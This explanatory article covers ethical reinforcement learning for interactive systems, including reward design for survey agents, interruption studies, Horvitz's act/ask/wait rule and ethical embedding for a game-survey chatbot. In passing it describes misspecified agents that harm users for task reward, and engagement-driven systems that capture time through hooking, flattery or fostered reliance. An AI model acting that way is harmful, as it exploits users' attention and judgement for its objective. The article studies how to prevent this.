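# Ethical reinforcement learning for interactive systems: pursuing a task while respecting the user's attention

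## The problem: a system rewarded only for its task ignores what it costs the user

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Many agents interact with people. They ask game players survey questions, decide when a phone should buzz, or ask a customer which of two flights to book. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each survey question its user answers. If it sends ten prompts and gets four answers, it scores 4, even if the other six prompts interrupted the user in a meeting or while working through a difficult paragraph. For systems like this, ethical reinforcement learning means changing what the agent learns so that it takes the six unanswered prompts into account.

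When the reward leaves out the burden on the user, training can increase that burden. If sixteen prompts a day would bring in six answers, training pushes the agent towards sixteen, because every prompt has some chance of an answer and none lowers the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the general case. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to everything else, and an agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. The paper's example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and knocks over a vase of water in its path.

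*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this worry as a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and a shared constraint means that more of one leaves less room for the others. If the machine keeps improving its objective until it can improve it no further, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any amount above that could be given up to gain more of a rewarded attribute. The paper's example is a content recommender whose designers reward advertising revenue and the quality of interactions but leave out diversity and the community's wellbeing. The constraint partly represents the user's limited attention. As the recommender optimizes its objective, total benefit rises for a while and then falls.

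A system rewarded only for its task has a reason to hurt the user only when doing so earns task reward. For a survey agent, it often does. But a user interrupted at a bad moment may dismiss the question, and then the task reward itself gives the agent a reason to wait. This protects users only from annoyance that makes them answer less, so a polite user who resents every prompt but answers them all gets no protection.

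### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The survey agent can either ask or wait, and its state might include the time of day, whether the user is typing, and the outcome of the last prompt. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run of interaction, in this case one day. Over many episodes the agent estimates how much reward tends to follow each action in each state, and shifts its policy towards the actions with higher estimates.

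The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, still starts from it. The model consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards, and a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, therefore requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. If users tire after twenty prompts in a week and the state doesn't include a count of prompts, the agent cannot tell a rested user from a tired one, even if the reward is well designed.

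What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, it gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for answers, not for courtesy, and a prompt sent now gets one answer but irritates the user enough to lose two answers ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the two lost answers weigh 2 × 0.9¹⁰, about 0.7, so the agent sends the prompt. With γ = 0.99, they weigh about 1.8, so it waits.

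Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". They also warn against using reward to teach an agent *how* to reach its goal. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may learn to take them and lose the game. A penalty for interrupting the user doesn't make this mistake if the designer wants the user left in peace for the user's own sake. Leaving the user in peace is then part of the goal, and a reward that omits it doesn't match what the designer wants.

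### Two numbers instead of one

Designers of dialogue systems had met this problem by 1997, when *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, discussed two telephone agents for train timetables. One confirmed each detail explicitly and succeeded more often, while the other included its confirmations in the next question and finished in about half the time. Which agent was better depended on how much callers valued their time relative to a correct booking. *PARADISE* therefore scored a system by its task success minus weighted dialogue costs, such as the number of turns, and estimated the weights from callers' satisfaction ratings.

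Reinforcement learning can keep the two quantities apart in the same way. At each step the agent receives two numbers: the task reward and a respect signal that measures how much its behaviour disturbs the user. Each policy then has two values. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that any two policies can be ranked by a single value, but not always by two. If one policy does better on answers but disturbs the user more, the two values alone don't determine which policy is preferable.

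Scalarisation combines the two values into a single number, usually a weighted sum. The table uses invented figures for five policies of the survey agent. Each score is the number of answers minus *w* times the number of ignored prompts.

| Prompts per day | Answers | Ignored | Score, *w* = 0.1 | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −14.0 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 4.3 | 1.5 | −9.0 |
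| 10 | 4 | 6 | 3.4 | 1.0 | −8.0 |
| 5, in breaks | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 3, in breaks | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Sending ten prompts is a poor choice at any weight, since five well-timed ones bring in as many answers with fewer disturbances. The remaining four policies form the Pareto front, meaning that no available policy does better than any of them on one count without doing worse on the other. An agent that starts below the front can disturb the user less without losing answers, as the step from ten prompts to five shows. Once on the front, it has to give up answers to reduce disturbances further. Going from sixteen prompts to five loses two answers and spares the user nine ignored prompts, while going from five to three loses one answer and spares only one ignored prompt.

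The weight *w* is hard to tune. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the penalty for a disturbance but doesn't change the best policy, which remains five prompts throughout. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.25 cuts the ignored prompts from ten to one. Engineers usually set a reward, watch the result and adjust, which Hayes and colleagues call a semi-blind process. They also object that this leaves engineers to decide a trade-off that the people affected should decide. How much disturbance is tolerable depends on the user, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) also stresses. The task and its side effect are also harder to compare when they come in different units, as answers and broken concentration do.

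Another problem with a weighted sum is that no value of *w* makes the twelve-prompt policy best. The sixteen-prompt policy beats it when *w* is below one third, and the five-prompt policy beats it when *w* is above one sixth. The twelve-prompt policy lies where the frontier curves inward, and weighted sums cannot select policies there. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a test suite for agents with several objectives, therefore uses other formulas, including Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. Suppose the ideal is six answers and no ignored prompts, and a missing answer counts seven times as much as an ignored prompt. The twelve-prompt policy is then best, with a largest shortfall of 7, against 10 for sixteen prompts and 14 for five.

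Whether the dent matters depends on whether the designer allows the agent to choose randomly between policies. An agent that picks at random each morning between sixteen prompts and five will average five answers and 5.5 ignored prompts, which is as many answers as the twelve-prompt policy gets, with fewer ignored prompts. Hayes and colleagues point out that such mixtures can replace every policy in a dent, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) had already concluded that computing the whole frontier is often unnecessary. But a good average does little for a user on a sixteen-prompt day. Hayes and colleagues distinguish cases where a person benefits from the average over many runs from cases where each run matters, and they note that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

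### What a system can take from its user

All of this requires a signal of whether the system respects the user's attention, and the number of ignored prompts is a crude one. It misses prompts that came at a bad moment but that the user answered anyway, and it counts every ignored prompt as equally bad.

An interruption is a demand on attention that the user did not request at that moment. The same prompt can badly disrupt the user's concentration or barely affect it, depending on when it arrives. *FocusBuddy* (2026) describes a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts desk workers to look after themselves. Its users complained most often about prompts that arrived during a presentation, a meeting or a hard problem. One user ignored two prompts while stuck on a hard problem, then got up and refilled the bottle when a third came just after they had solved it.

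Questions also take effort, and counting them misses most of it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compares customer-service agents that each ask one question. One asks the user to confirm their only order, and another proposes a replacement that only the user can approve. To tell such cases apart, the paper gives every question a basic penalty. It adds a further penalty if the question is hard to read, and another if it was avoidable because the answer was already in the conversation or available through the agent's tools. Exchanges that the service's rules require, such as identity checks, are exempt.

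Users lose patience with prompts over days or weeks, so the decline isn't visible in any single prompt. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), a guide for researchers testing health apps, uses the term habituation for the drop in responsiveness that frequent notifications cause. The 2021 version adds that people may eventually stop noticing the prompts altogether. This accumulating fatigue or annoyance is called burden. *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (2023) includes burden in the reward as a quadratic function of the number of notifications a user has received, so the penalty grows faster than that number. Limiting burden partly helps the system's task as well as the user, since a person who no longer notices prompts won't respond to them. An agent that optimizes over a short horizon will detect this loss only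 when it is too late to prevent.

A survey agent disturbs users as a by-product of its task, but other systems may gain from taking users' time or influencing their judgement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives two reasons why the content that holds people longest may not serve them best. It may keep them hooked, or it may just take longer to give them what they came for, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Conversational systems can also use subtler means, such as flattery and encouraging reliance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, tells the model not to flatter users or foster reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. When a system is rewarded for minutes of use, the time it captures is its task reward, so better training makes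 the problem worse.

### Two meanings of "engagement"

Much of the literature uses the word "engagement" in discussing both protecting people's attention and capturing it. Miquel Ribé (2017), in *From Attention to Participation*, traced the confusion to two research traditions. In human-computer interaction research, engagement first meant a psychological state close to being attentive and absorbed. In the social sciences it meant participation, which on the web came to be measured by counting pages visited, votes, comments and shares.

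Questionnaires still use the psychological sense of engagement. *Systematic improvement of user engagement with academic titles using computational linguistics* (2019) reproduces a definition of focused attention that includes concentration, absorption and losing track of time. The commercial sense appears in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022), which says that platforms record how long people stay, how much they post and whether they come back. It calls these measures mere proxies and notes that more time on a platform doesn't necessarily mean more engagement. Miquel Ribé similarly criticized research in the psychological tradition for defining engagement by what goes on in the user's mind but measuring it by clicks.

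The two senses of "engagement" call for opposite behaviour from an agent that must decide whether to speak. Roselló-Marín, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues built a chatbot that surveys people while they play a video game. They use "engagement" for the player's involvement in the game, and in their design, respect means not disturbing that involvement. A product team with an engagement target would want the chatbot to draw the player in. To keep the two senses separate, we can call the user's involvement in their own activity *absorption* and how much people use a product *platform engagement*. Both can rise together, as when a good game keeps someone playing, but a system that has to interrupt the activity to get a click raises platform engagement while reducing absorption.

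### Where the respect can go

Researchers have tried to build respect into almost every part of the learning problem, most often the reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed attempts to make learning agents behave ethically and listed 22 papers that change the reward function and eight that change the policy function. They also found few shared test settings. Most papers compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics, so there is little evidence that one method beats another.

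For systems that deal with users, the main approaches differ as follows.

- Weighing adds the respect signal to the task reward and looks for the right weight, which a method known as ethical embedding computes so that the best policy puts respect first.
- A penalty subtracts an amount that the designer has fixed in advance for each unwanted prompt or wasted question.
- A limit leaves the task reward as it is and rules out policies whose expected cost exceeds a stated level, an arrangement known as a constrained decision process.
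- An interruption budget caps the number of optional questions and refuses the next one, however useful it might be.
- A longer horizon makes today's prompt count against next month's answers, if the state records how tired the user is.
- Changing the task reward itself is the remedy for captured time and judgement, since a system that earns more the longer people stay can honour any cap on prompts and still hold them.

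## What an interruption costs and how a system can measure it

All of these methods need an estimate of how much a prompt burdens the person who receives it. Researchers have measured that burden by interrupting people on purpose, and they disagree on whether interruptions waste time, cause stress or do both.

### Interrupting people in the laboratory

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested how much the timing of an interruption matters. Each of their 50 participants did 18 computer tasks, typically about 30 seconds long, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. Twelve times per session, a window covered the work with an extra job, either picking a headline for a news summary or deciding whether to buy or sell a share. All participants did the same work, but the window appeared about halfway through a task for half of them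 and between tasks for the other half.

Bailey and Konstan found that people took longer to finish a task when a window interrupted it with an extra job, even excluding the time spent on that job. Adding took 24% longer, counting words 27% longer, and filling in a registration form only 3% longer. Windows that appeared between tasks caused no detectable slowing. On an annoyance scale from 1 to 25, people rated mid-task windows 11.4 on average and windows between tasks 7.3. Scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 20 to 80, rose over the session by 11.7 points in the mid-task group and 6.3 in the between-task group. Bailey and Konstan report that holding the windows back until the next breakpoint delayed them by no more than a few seconds.

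The mid-task group also made about twice as many errors, roughly two in ten tasks compared with one in ten. But people in that group made as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that participants were reserving some attention for the next window. If so, some of the harm occurs when no prompt arrives, and a system that measures only the seconds after each prompt will miss it.

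In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that interruptions can make people work faster. They asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human-resources manager answering twelve emails. In two rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged with a question every two minutes. The questions were about personnel in one round and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. A third round had no interruptions. The times below exclude the minutes spent on the supervisor's questions, and the ratings use a 20-point scale.

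| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Time pressure | 11.02 | 12.69 | 12.17 |
| Effort | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |

The emails were as polite as before and had no more errors. Mark and colleagues think people made up for the time they expected to lose by working faster and writing less, and became more stressed as a result. Writing less probably explains only part of the time saved, because with same-topic questions the emails were 7% shorter but took 11% less time.

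The two experiments' results for speed may differ because a busy person can write a shorter email but can't add fewer numbers. In both, interruptions caused strain. A working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), reports the reverse of the email study, with longer task times and no effect on stress, pressure or flow. Lost time is therefore a poor measure of strain. An agent penalized only for its user's lost time would have recorded the supervisor's calls as a benefit of more than two minutes.

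### Horvitz's rule: wait, ask or act

People may still welcome an interruption that brings them something useful. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned the comparison of benefit and cost into a decision rule. His example is LookOut, a program that scans each email a user opens and can put a meeting in the calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimates the probability *p* that the user wants this. Each combination of what the program does and what the user wants has a utility *u* between 0 and 1, which gives two expected values:

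value of acting = *p* · u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = *p* · u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(wait, unwanted)

The program should act when acting has a higher expected value than not acting, which is when the probability that the user wants help is above a threshold, *p*\*. If *B* is what the user gains from wanted help and *L* is what they lose from unwanted help, then *p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*). The more the user loses from a mistaken interruption, the surer the program has to be that they want help.

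LookOut can also ask the user first. A question disrupts the user less than an unwanted calendar window, but it still takes attention, even from a user who wants the help. The utilities below are invented, and the last column applies them to an email with *p* = 0.6.

| Option | User wants help | User doesn't | Expected value at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
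| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Asking is best here. With these utilities, the program should wait when *p* is below 0.5, act when it is above 0.83, and ask in between. Suppose the user is writing, and any interruption lowers the utility by a further 0.1. The value of asking falls to 0.72, so the program should wait. Asking is now worthwhile only if *p* is at least 0.67.

The classifier can learn *p* from old emails, but their text doesn't show how much a pop-up bothers the reader, so a designer needs other evidence to set the utilities.

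### What a system can observe

Sensors can help a system judge whether someone is busy. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues note in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* that people can usually tell quickly whether someone is free to talk, while computers are largely unaware of the social situation around them. Microsoft's summary of a talk on this research, *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, reports that an ordinary laptop with no added sensors can support models that spot "Highly Non-Interruptible" situations significantly better than human observers. But such a model estimates only how available someone is, and a person in a meeting may still want to hear that their next train is cancelled.

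Other systems estimate whether help would be useful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, used records of the files, applications and web pages people use to train a small model that decides when to call on a language model for a suggestion. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event. With one of the language models they tested, the share of suggestions that were appropriate rose from 15% to 57%, while the system still caught 97% of the occasions for help. The training labels record whether there was a task worth suggesting or whether someone accepted the suggestion, but not annoyance, so a false alarm counts the same during a coffee break as in the middle of a difficult paragraph.

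A dismissal shows that the user saw the prompt and turned it down, but not why. LookOut responds to "no", "not now" and "go away" in the same way, by disappearing at once. That is courteous, but an agent learning from these replies should distinguish them. "Not now" is mainly evidence about timing, and an agent that treats it as a lack of interest may stop offering something the user would have wanted an hour later. Users can also abandon the whole system, and the agent can then no longer learn from them. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) cites evidence that annoyance with notifications leads people to uninstall apps.

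Silence is harder to interpret. The user may be away from the device, indifferent to the question, or too annoyed to answer. LookOut waits for a time that depends on *p*, then apologizes and leaves, whether the user is busy or uninterested. An agent that treats every silence as annoyance will learn to avoid sending prompts to an empty room, where they disturb nobody, while an agent that treats silence as harmless will keep prompting people who have stopped replying because they are annoyed.

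A user's silence doesn't mean approval. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers of a robot waiter a button to press whenever it made a mistake. In 50 tasks, people pressed it eight times, and the robot recovered each time. It failed seven other tasks with no press. Some customers hadn't noticed the mistake, and younger children found it hard to judge when to step in. If the robot had counted every task without a press as a success, it would have been wrong about seven of those 42 tasks.

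Response time is ambiguous too. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, people finished the extra jobs about 15% faster when the jobs interrupted a task, although the difference was only marginally significant. They were probably in a hurry to get back to work. An agent that takes quick answers as a sign of willingness could therefore learn to prefer the moments when it disturbs people most. A slow answer might mean that the user was reluctant, was thinking carefully, or just finished a sentence first.

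Asking people is the most direct way to measure annoyance, but the question itself interrupts them. Bailey and Konstan measured anxiety only before and after the session, because repeating a 20-item questionnaire after each condition was impractical. This gave them one change in score for twelve interruptions, which is enough to compare two groups, but a learning agent needs data on which prompts raised anxiety.

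### When asking less gives the user more to do

Counting interruptions also leaves out the work a question can save. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a household robot that has to learn whose mug is whose and where things belong. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. While the user handles an object, the system lists what it doesn't yet know about that object and gives each gap two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to the current activity and one for usefulness in later tasks. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the gap with the highest product, or stays quiet if every product is zero. If someone is drinking from a cup, it might ask what they usually drink from it. The formula has no term for how much the question disturbs the user.

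Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tried three ways of teaching the robot in a mock home, one per round. In each round they unpacked five everyday objects and put them away. In one round the robot asked nothing, and participants decided what to tell it. In another it asked its questions after the tidying, and in the remaining round it asked them along the way. The robot could ask at most three questions per object. Hu and colleagues varied the order of the rounds across participants, who rated several kinds of burden from 1 to 7 after each round.

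| Average rating | User leads | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Watching for gaps in the robot's knowledge | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall what they had done with an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

The clearest result was that the robot's questions, whether asked during the task or afterwards, relieved people of much of the work of watching for gaps in their explanations. When the robot asked nothing, people had to guess what it needed to know and worried about what they had left out. One participant hadn't thought to explain which drinks went in which cups. But when the questions came at the end, participants had to remember where they had put things and why, and one walked back to the table to look.

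The evidence on interruption is weaker. Asking during the task had the highest score, but the difference across all three conditions was not significant (*p* = 0.096), and a direct comparison with asking afterwards was barely significant (*p* = 0.046). One participant had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first, so some of the disturbance may have come from the system being slow. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

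Eleven of the 18 participants liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to lead. Some of those who chose questions during the task admitted that the questions broke their flow. One would rather be "interrupted a few times on the spot" than worry later about what the robot had missed. Another preferred to answer afterwards, in a comfortable place. These were first impressions from a single session, and Hu and colleagues didn't check whether the robot learned more, or more accurately, in any condition.

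A respect signal that only counted questions would give the silent robot a perfect score, yet 11 of the 18 participants ranked it last. It asked nothing, so they had to work out what it needed to know. The restaurant robot also shifts work to people, because customers have to watch for its mistakes. They didn't seem to mind, as average anxiety was 2.2 on a five-point scale with the button and 3.1 without it. The robot succeeded in 86% of tasks with the button and 55% without it. However, different people took part in the two conditions, and the button can't explain the whole improvement, because the robot would have succeeded in 70% of the tasks with the button even without the eight recoveries. An agent that asks fewer questions but makes more mistakes should therefore count the effort of catching and correcting those mistakes as part of the burden it places on the user.

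### The cost as a term in the objective

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, include the cost of interrupting in the objective of an assistant that follows a conversation and offers help unasked. The assistant should maximize

J = E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(δₜ, Aₜ) − λ · C(δₜ, Aₜ) ) ]

δₜ is the user's unspoken need at step *t*, and Aₜ is the help the system gives. *R* measures how well the help meets the need, and *C* is the cost of stepping in unnecessarily, at a bad moment or with the wrong help. E is the average over possible conversations, and γ is the discount factor. The weight λ plays the same role as *w* in the survey example, so the formula is a scalarisation of task reward and respect signal. If γ is 0, the assistant weighs benefit against cost one step at a time, as Horvitz's rule does.

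Suppose a piece of help is worth 1 to the user and λ is 0.1 (both figures are invented), and use Bailey and Konstan's average annoyance ratings for *C*. In mid-task, the net value of the help is 1 − 0.1 × 11.4 = −0.14, so the assistant should keep quiet. At a breakpoint, it is 1 − 0.1 × 7.3 = 0.27, so the assistant should speak. The formula can account for timing if *C* does. But *C* depends only on the present need and the present help, so as written, it is no higher for the twentieth bad interruption of the day than for the first.

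Xie and colleagues trained their model with a substitute for this cost. At each turn, the model chooses to stay silent, give a quick answer, or search its memory for a fuller one. Fixed rules check the format of its output and whether it stepped in at an appropriate time. Another language model then scores the help from 1 to 5 on how well it matches a reference answer, how plausible it is, and how necessary it is. People who knew the conversations had corrected the reference answers. The reward therefore reflects judgements about whether help was needed, but does not measure how much an unneeded offer bothered the user.

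Xie and colleagues tested the model on 100 recorded sessions with 3,936 turns, about 42% of which called for help. This training raised the underlying model's accuracy on those turns from 28.8% to 83.1%, but lowered its accuracy on turns that called for silence from 88.9% to 85.2%. In an average session of 39 turns, that means about nine more useful interventions and one more needless one. By this count, the training benefits the user unless a needless interruption does roughly ten times as much harm as a useful one does good. The benchmark can't be used to determine whether it does, because its main score gives equal weight to accuracy on the two kinds of turn.

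## Weighting respect so that it comes first: the survey chatbot

In Xie and colleagues' formula, the designer picks λ, the weight given to needless interruptions. Designers who have decided that respect must come first can compute the weight instead. Ethical embedding, a method from researchers at the University of Barcelona and Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, finds the smallest weight at which the best policy is also the most respectful. The group applied it to the chatbot that surveys people while they play a video game, and presented this as the method's first use outside toy problems.

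### A survey during a game of Pong

Game designers usually give testers a questionnaire after they finish playing. In *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-Game Surveys*, Roselló-Marín, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2022) object that testers may have forgotten details by then, and that a long list of questions bores or tires them. A chatbot can ask questions during play, while impressions are fresh, but it can also spoil the game.

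The game is a one-player version of Pong in which the player moves a paddle up and down with the arrow keys to hit a bouncing ball. It has three levels, with a menu at the start and another showing the score after each level. The chatbot stays at the bottom of the screen throughout. Its 12 questions come from a standard questionnaire on game satisfaction and cover topics such as enjoyment, ease of use and visual style. The player can give a rating (a valid answer), press "Skip" or "N/A", or ignore the question and keep playing. The chatbot never repeats a skipped question. "N/A" means that the player can't answer yet, so the chatbot may ask again later. While the player ignores a question, the chatbot cannot ask another.

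At each step the chatbot can ask or wait. The state records the level, whether the player is in a menu or in play, whether the player is absorbed in the game, and whether the last answer was valid and quick. That makes about fifty combinations, few enough for the chatbot to keep a separate estimate for each. Roselló-Marín and colleagues count players as absorbed if they are moving the paddle, but not if they are in a menu or the paddle is still because play is slow. A player who has already put the paddle in the right place and is watching the ball arrive would therefore count as free to talk.

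Learning by trial and error takes hundreds of games, so a program simulates the player. For each question, it makes up to three random choices: whether to ignore it, whether to skip it, and whether to press "N/A". If it does none of these, it gives a valid answer. The chance of "N/A" halves with each level. The table below counts levels from 1, and its last column comes from multiplying the chances together.

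| When the chatbot asks | Ignore | Skip | "N/A" | Valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting menu | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| During play, levels 1, 2 and 3 | 10% | 30% | 20%, 10%, 5% | 50%, 57%, 60% |
| Menus after levels 1, 2 and 3 | 0% | 5% | 15%, 7.5%, 3.75% | 81%, 88%, 91% |

This simulated player is as willing to answer the twelfth question as the first, so the chatbot can't learn anything from it about the burden of being questioned.

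### Task reward, norms and praise

The task reward is 1 for each valid answer and 0 otherwise. The respect signal is the sum of two rewards. The normative reward is −2 when the chatbot breaks a norm, and the evaluative reward is +1 when it does something praiseworthy.

| What happens | Task | Normative | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks at a quiet moment, gets a quick valid answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
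| Asks at a quiet moment, gets a slow valid answer | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Asks at a quiet moment, gets no valid answer | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Asks an absorbed player, gets a valid answer | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Asks an absorbed player, gets no valid answer | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Waits at a quiet moment | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Waits while the player is absorbed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distinction between norms and praise comes from moral philosophy. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out that some acts, such as charity, are good but not obligatory, so a list of duties and prohibitions is incomplete. They therefore define a moral value as a set of norms plus a function that rates how praiseworthy each action is. An agent loses points for breaking a norm, gains points for a praiseworthy action, and gets 0 for anything else,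 including conduct that is bad but permitted. For the chatbot, leaving an absorbed player alone is a duty, and getting a quick, valid answer at a quiet moment is praiseworthy.

Only some of these rewards protect the player. The chatbot loses 2 points for interrupting an absorbed player, but it also loses 2 points for staying silent while a menu is on the screen, which does the player no harm. Roselló-Marín and colleagues added that penalty to keep the chatbot from wasting quiet moments, which helps the survey more than the player. The chatbot also loses 2 points when the player answers slowly, even if the player was using the time to think. Since the chatbot earns praise only for valid answers, its respect signal partly measures how well the survey is going.

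### Finding the smallest sufficient weight

Ethical embedding scores each policy by task + *w* × respect. Suppose a chatbot has only four possible policies, with the invented values below.

| Policy | Task | Respect | Total, *w* = 0.1 | Total, *w* = 0.25 | Total, *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only in menus | 6 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Asks rarely, at random | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
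| Asks in menus and slow play | 8 | −2 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Asks constantly | 9 | −8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The method begins by keeping every policy that is best for some value of the weight *w*. Constant asking is best when *w* is below 1/6, asking in menus and slow play is best between 1/6 and 1/3, and asking only in menus is best above 1/3. The policy of asking rarely is never best, so the method discards it. The remaining policies form the convex hull.

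Next, the method picks the most respectful policy on the hull, with values (6, 4), and the runner-up in respect, with values (8, −2). It then solves for the weight at which the more respectful policy wins:

6 + 4*w* > 8 − 2*w*, so *w* > 1/3

It doesn't need to check the other policies. As the weight rises, the best policy moves along the hull from less to more respectful, so the runner-up is the last policy that the most respectful one has to beat. The runner-up must be on the hull. The policy that asks rarely is the second most respectful of all four, but it is not on the hull. Using it for the comparison would give *w* > 1/8, which is too low a bound, because at a weight of 0.2 the chatbot would still ask during slow play.

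With two actions in each of fifty states, there are about 10¹⁵ policies, too many to list, so the researchers use an algorithm called convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration gives each state a provisional value, then repeatedly replaces it with the highest available total of immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing. The convex hull version keeps a set of (task, respect) pairs for each state instead of a single number. In each round, it computes the pairs that each action could lead to and discards those that would not be best under any weight. Once the sets stop changing, the set for the starting state is the hull.

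This calculation requires the probability of moving from each state to every other, which Roselló-Marín and colleagues estimated by running the game 500 times. They found that *w* had to exceed 0.49237, and set it to 0.5. At that weight, breaking a norm cancels out the reward for exactly one valid answer. A question to an absorbed player earns 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 points if it gets a valid answer and −1 if it doesn't, while waiting earns 0. In a menu, a question that gets a quick, valid answer earns 1.5 points, and waiting loses 1.

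Larger weights would also put respect first. The method takes the smallest one that does, to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains. The weight depends on the scale of the respect rewards, so it doesn't measure how much respect matters. If the designers had made every respect reward ten times larger, the weight would have been ten times smaller and the policy the same.

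### What the theorem guarantees

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the problem has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy, meaning one that never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as any policy can. With that weight, every policy that maximises the weighted reward is ethical and collects as much task reward as any ethical policy can. They call such a policy ethical-optimal. The proof relies on the fact that an ethical policy has more respect than any unethical one. Any extra task reward an unethical policy collects is finite, so a large enough weight on respect outweighs it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states a similar result for a version with a single reward for ethical behaviour.

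The theorem doesn't limit how much task reward the agent may lose by behaving ethically. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' example, an agent travelling to its destination finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or spend time carrying it to a bin. Three policies lie on the hull.

| Policy | Task value | Respect value | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
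| Throws the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Carries the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

With a weight of 7.1, the agent learned to use the bin, but its task value was 87% lower than the careless policy's. The discount factor of 0.7 exaggerates this loss, because it makes a reward two steps later worth only about half as much. Still, the example shows that ethical embedding can greatly reduce task value even when it works as intended.

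The Pong chatbot doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because no policy can be sure of getting through a game without breaking a norm. In the starting menu, the simulated player never gives a valid answer, so the chatbot loses 2 points if it asks. It also loses 2 points if it waits, because the player isn't absorbed. In later menus, waiting always breaks a norm and asking risks an invalid answer. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set such moral dilemmas aside by assuming that a value's norms never contradict each other. With a large enough weight, the policy with the highest respect score will still be optimal, but it will break norms too. The relative sizes of the penalty and the bonus can then affect which policy scores highest, whereas they wouldn't matter if there were a policy that never broke a norm.

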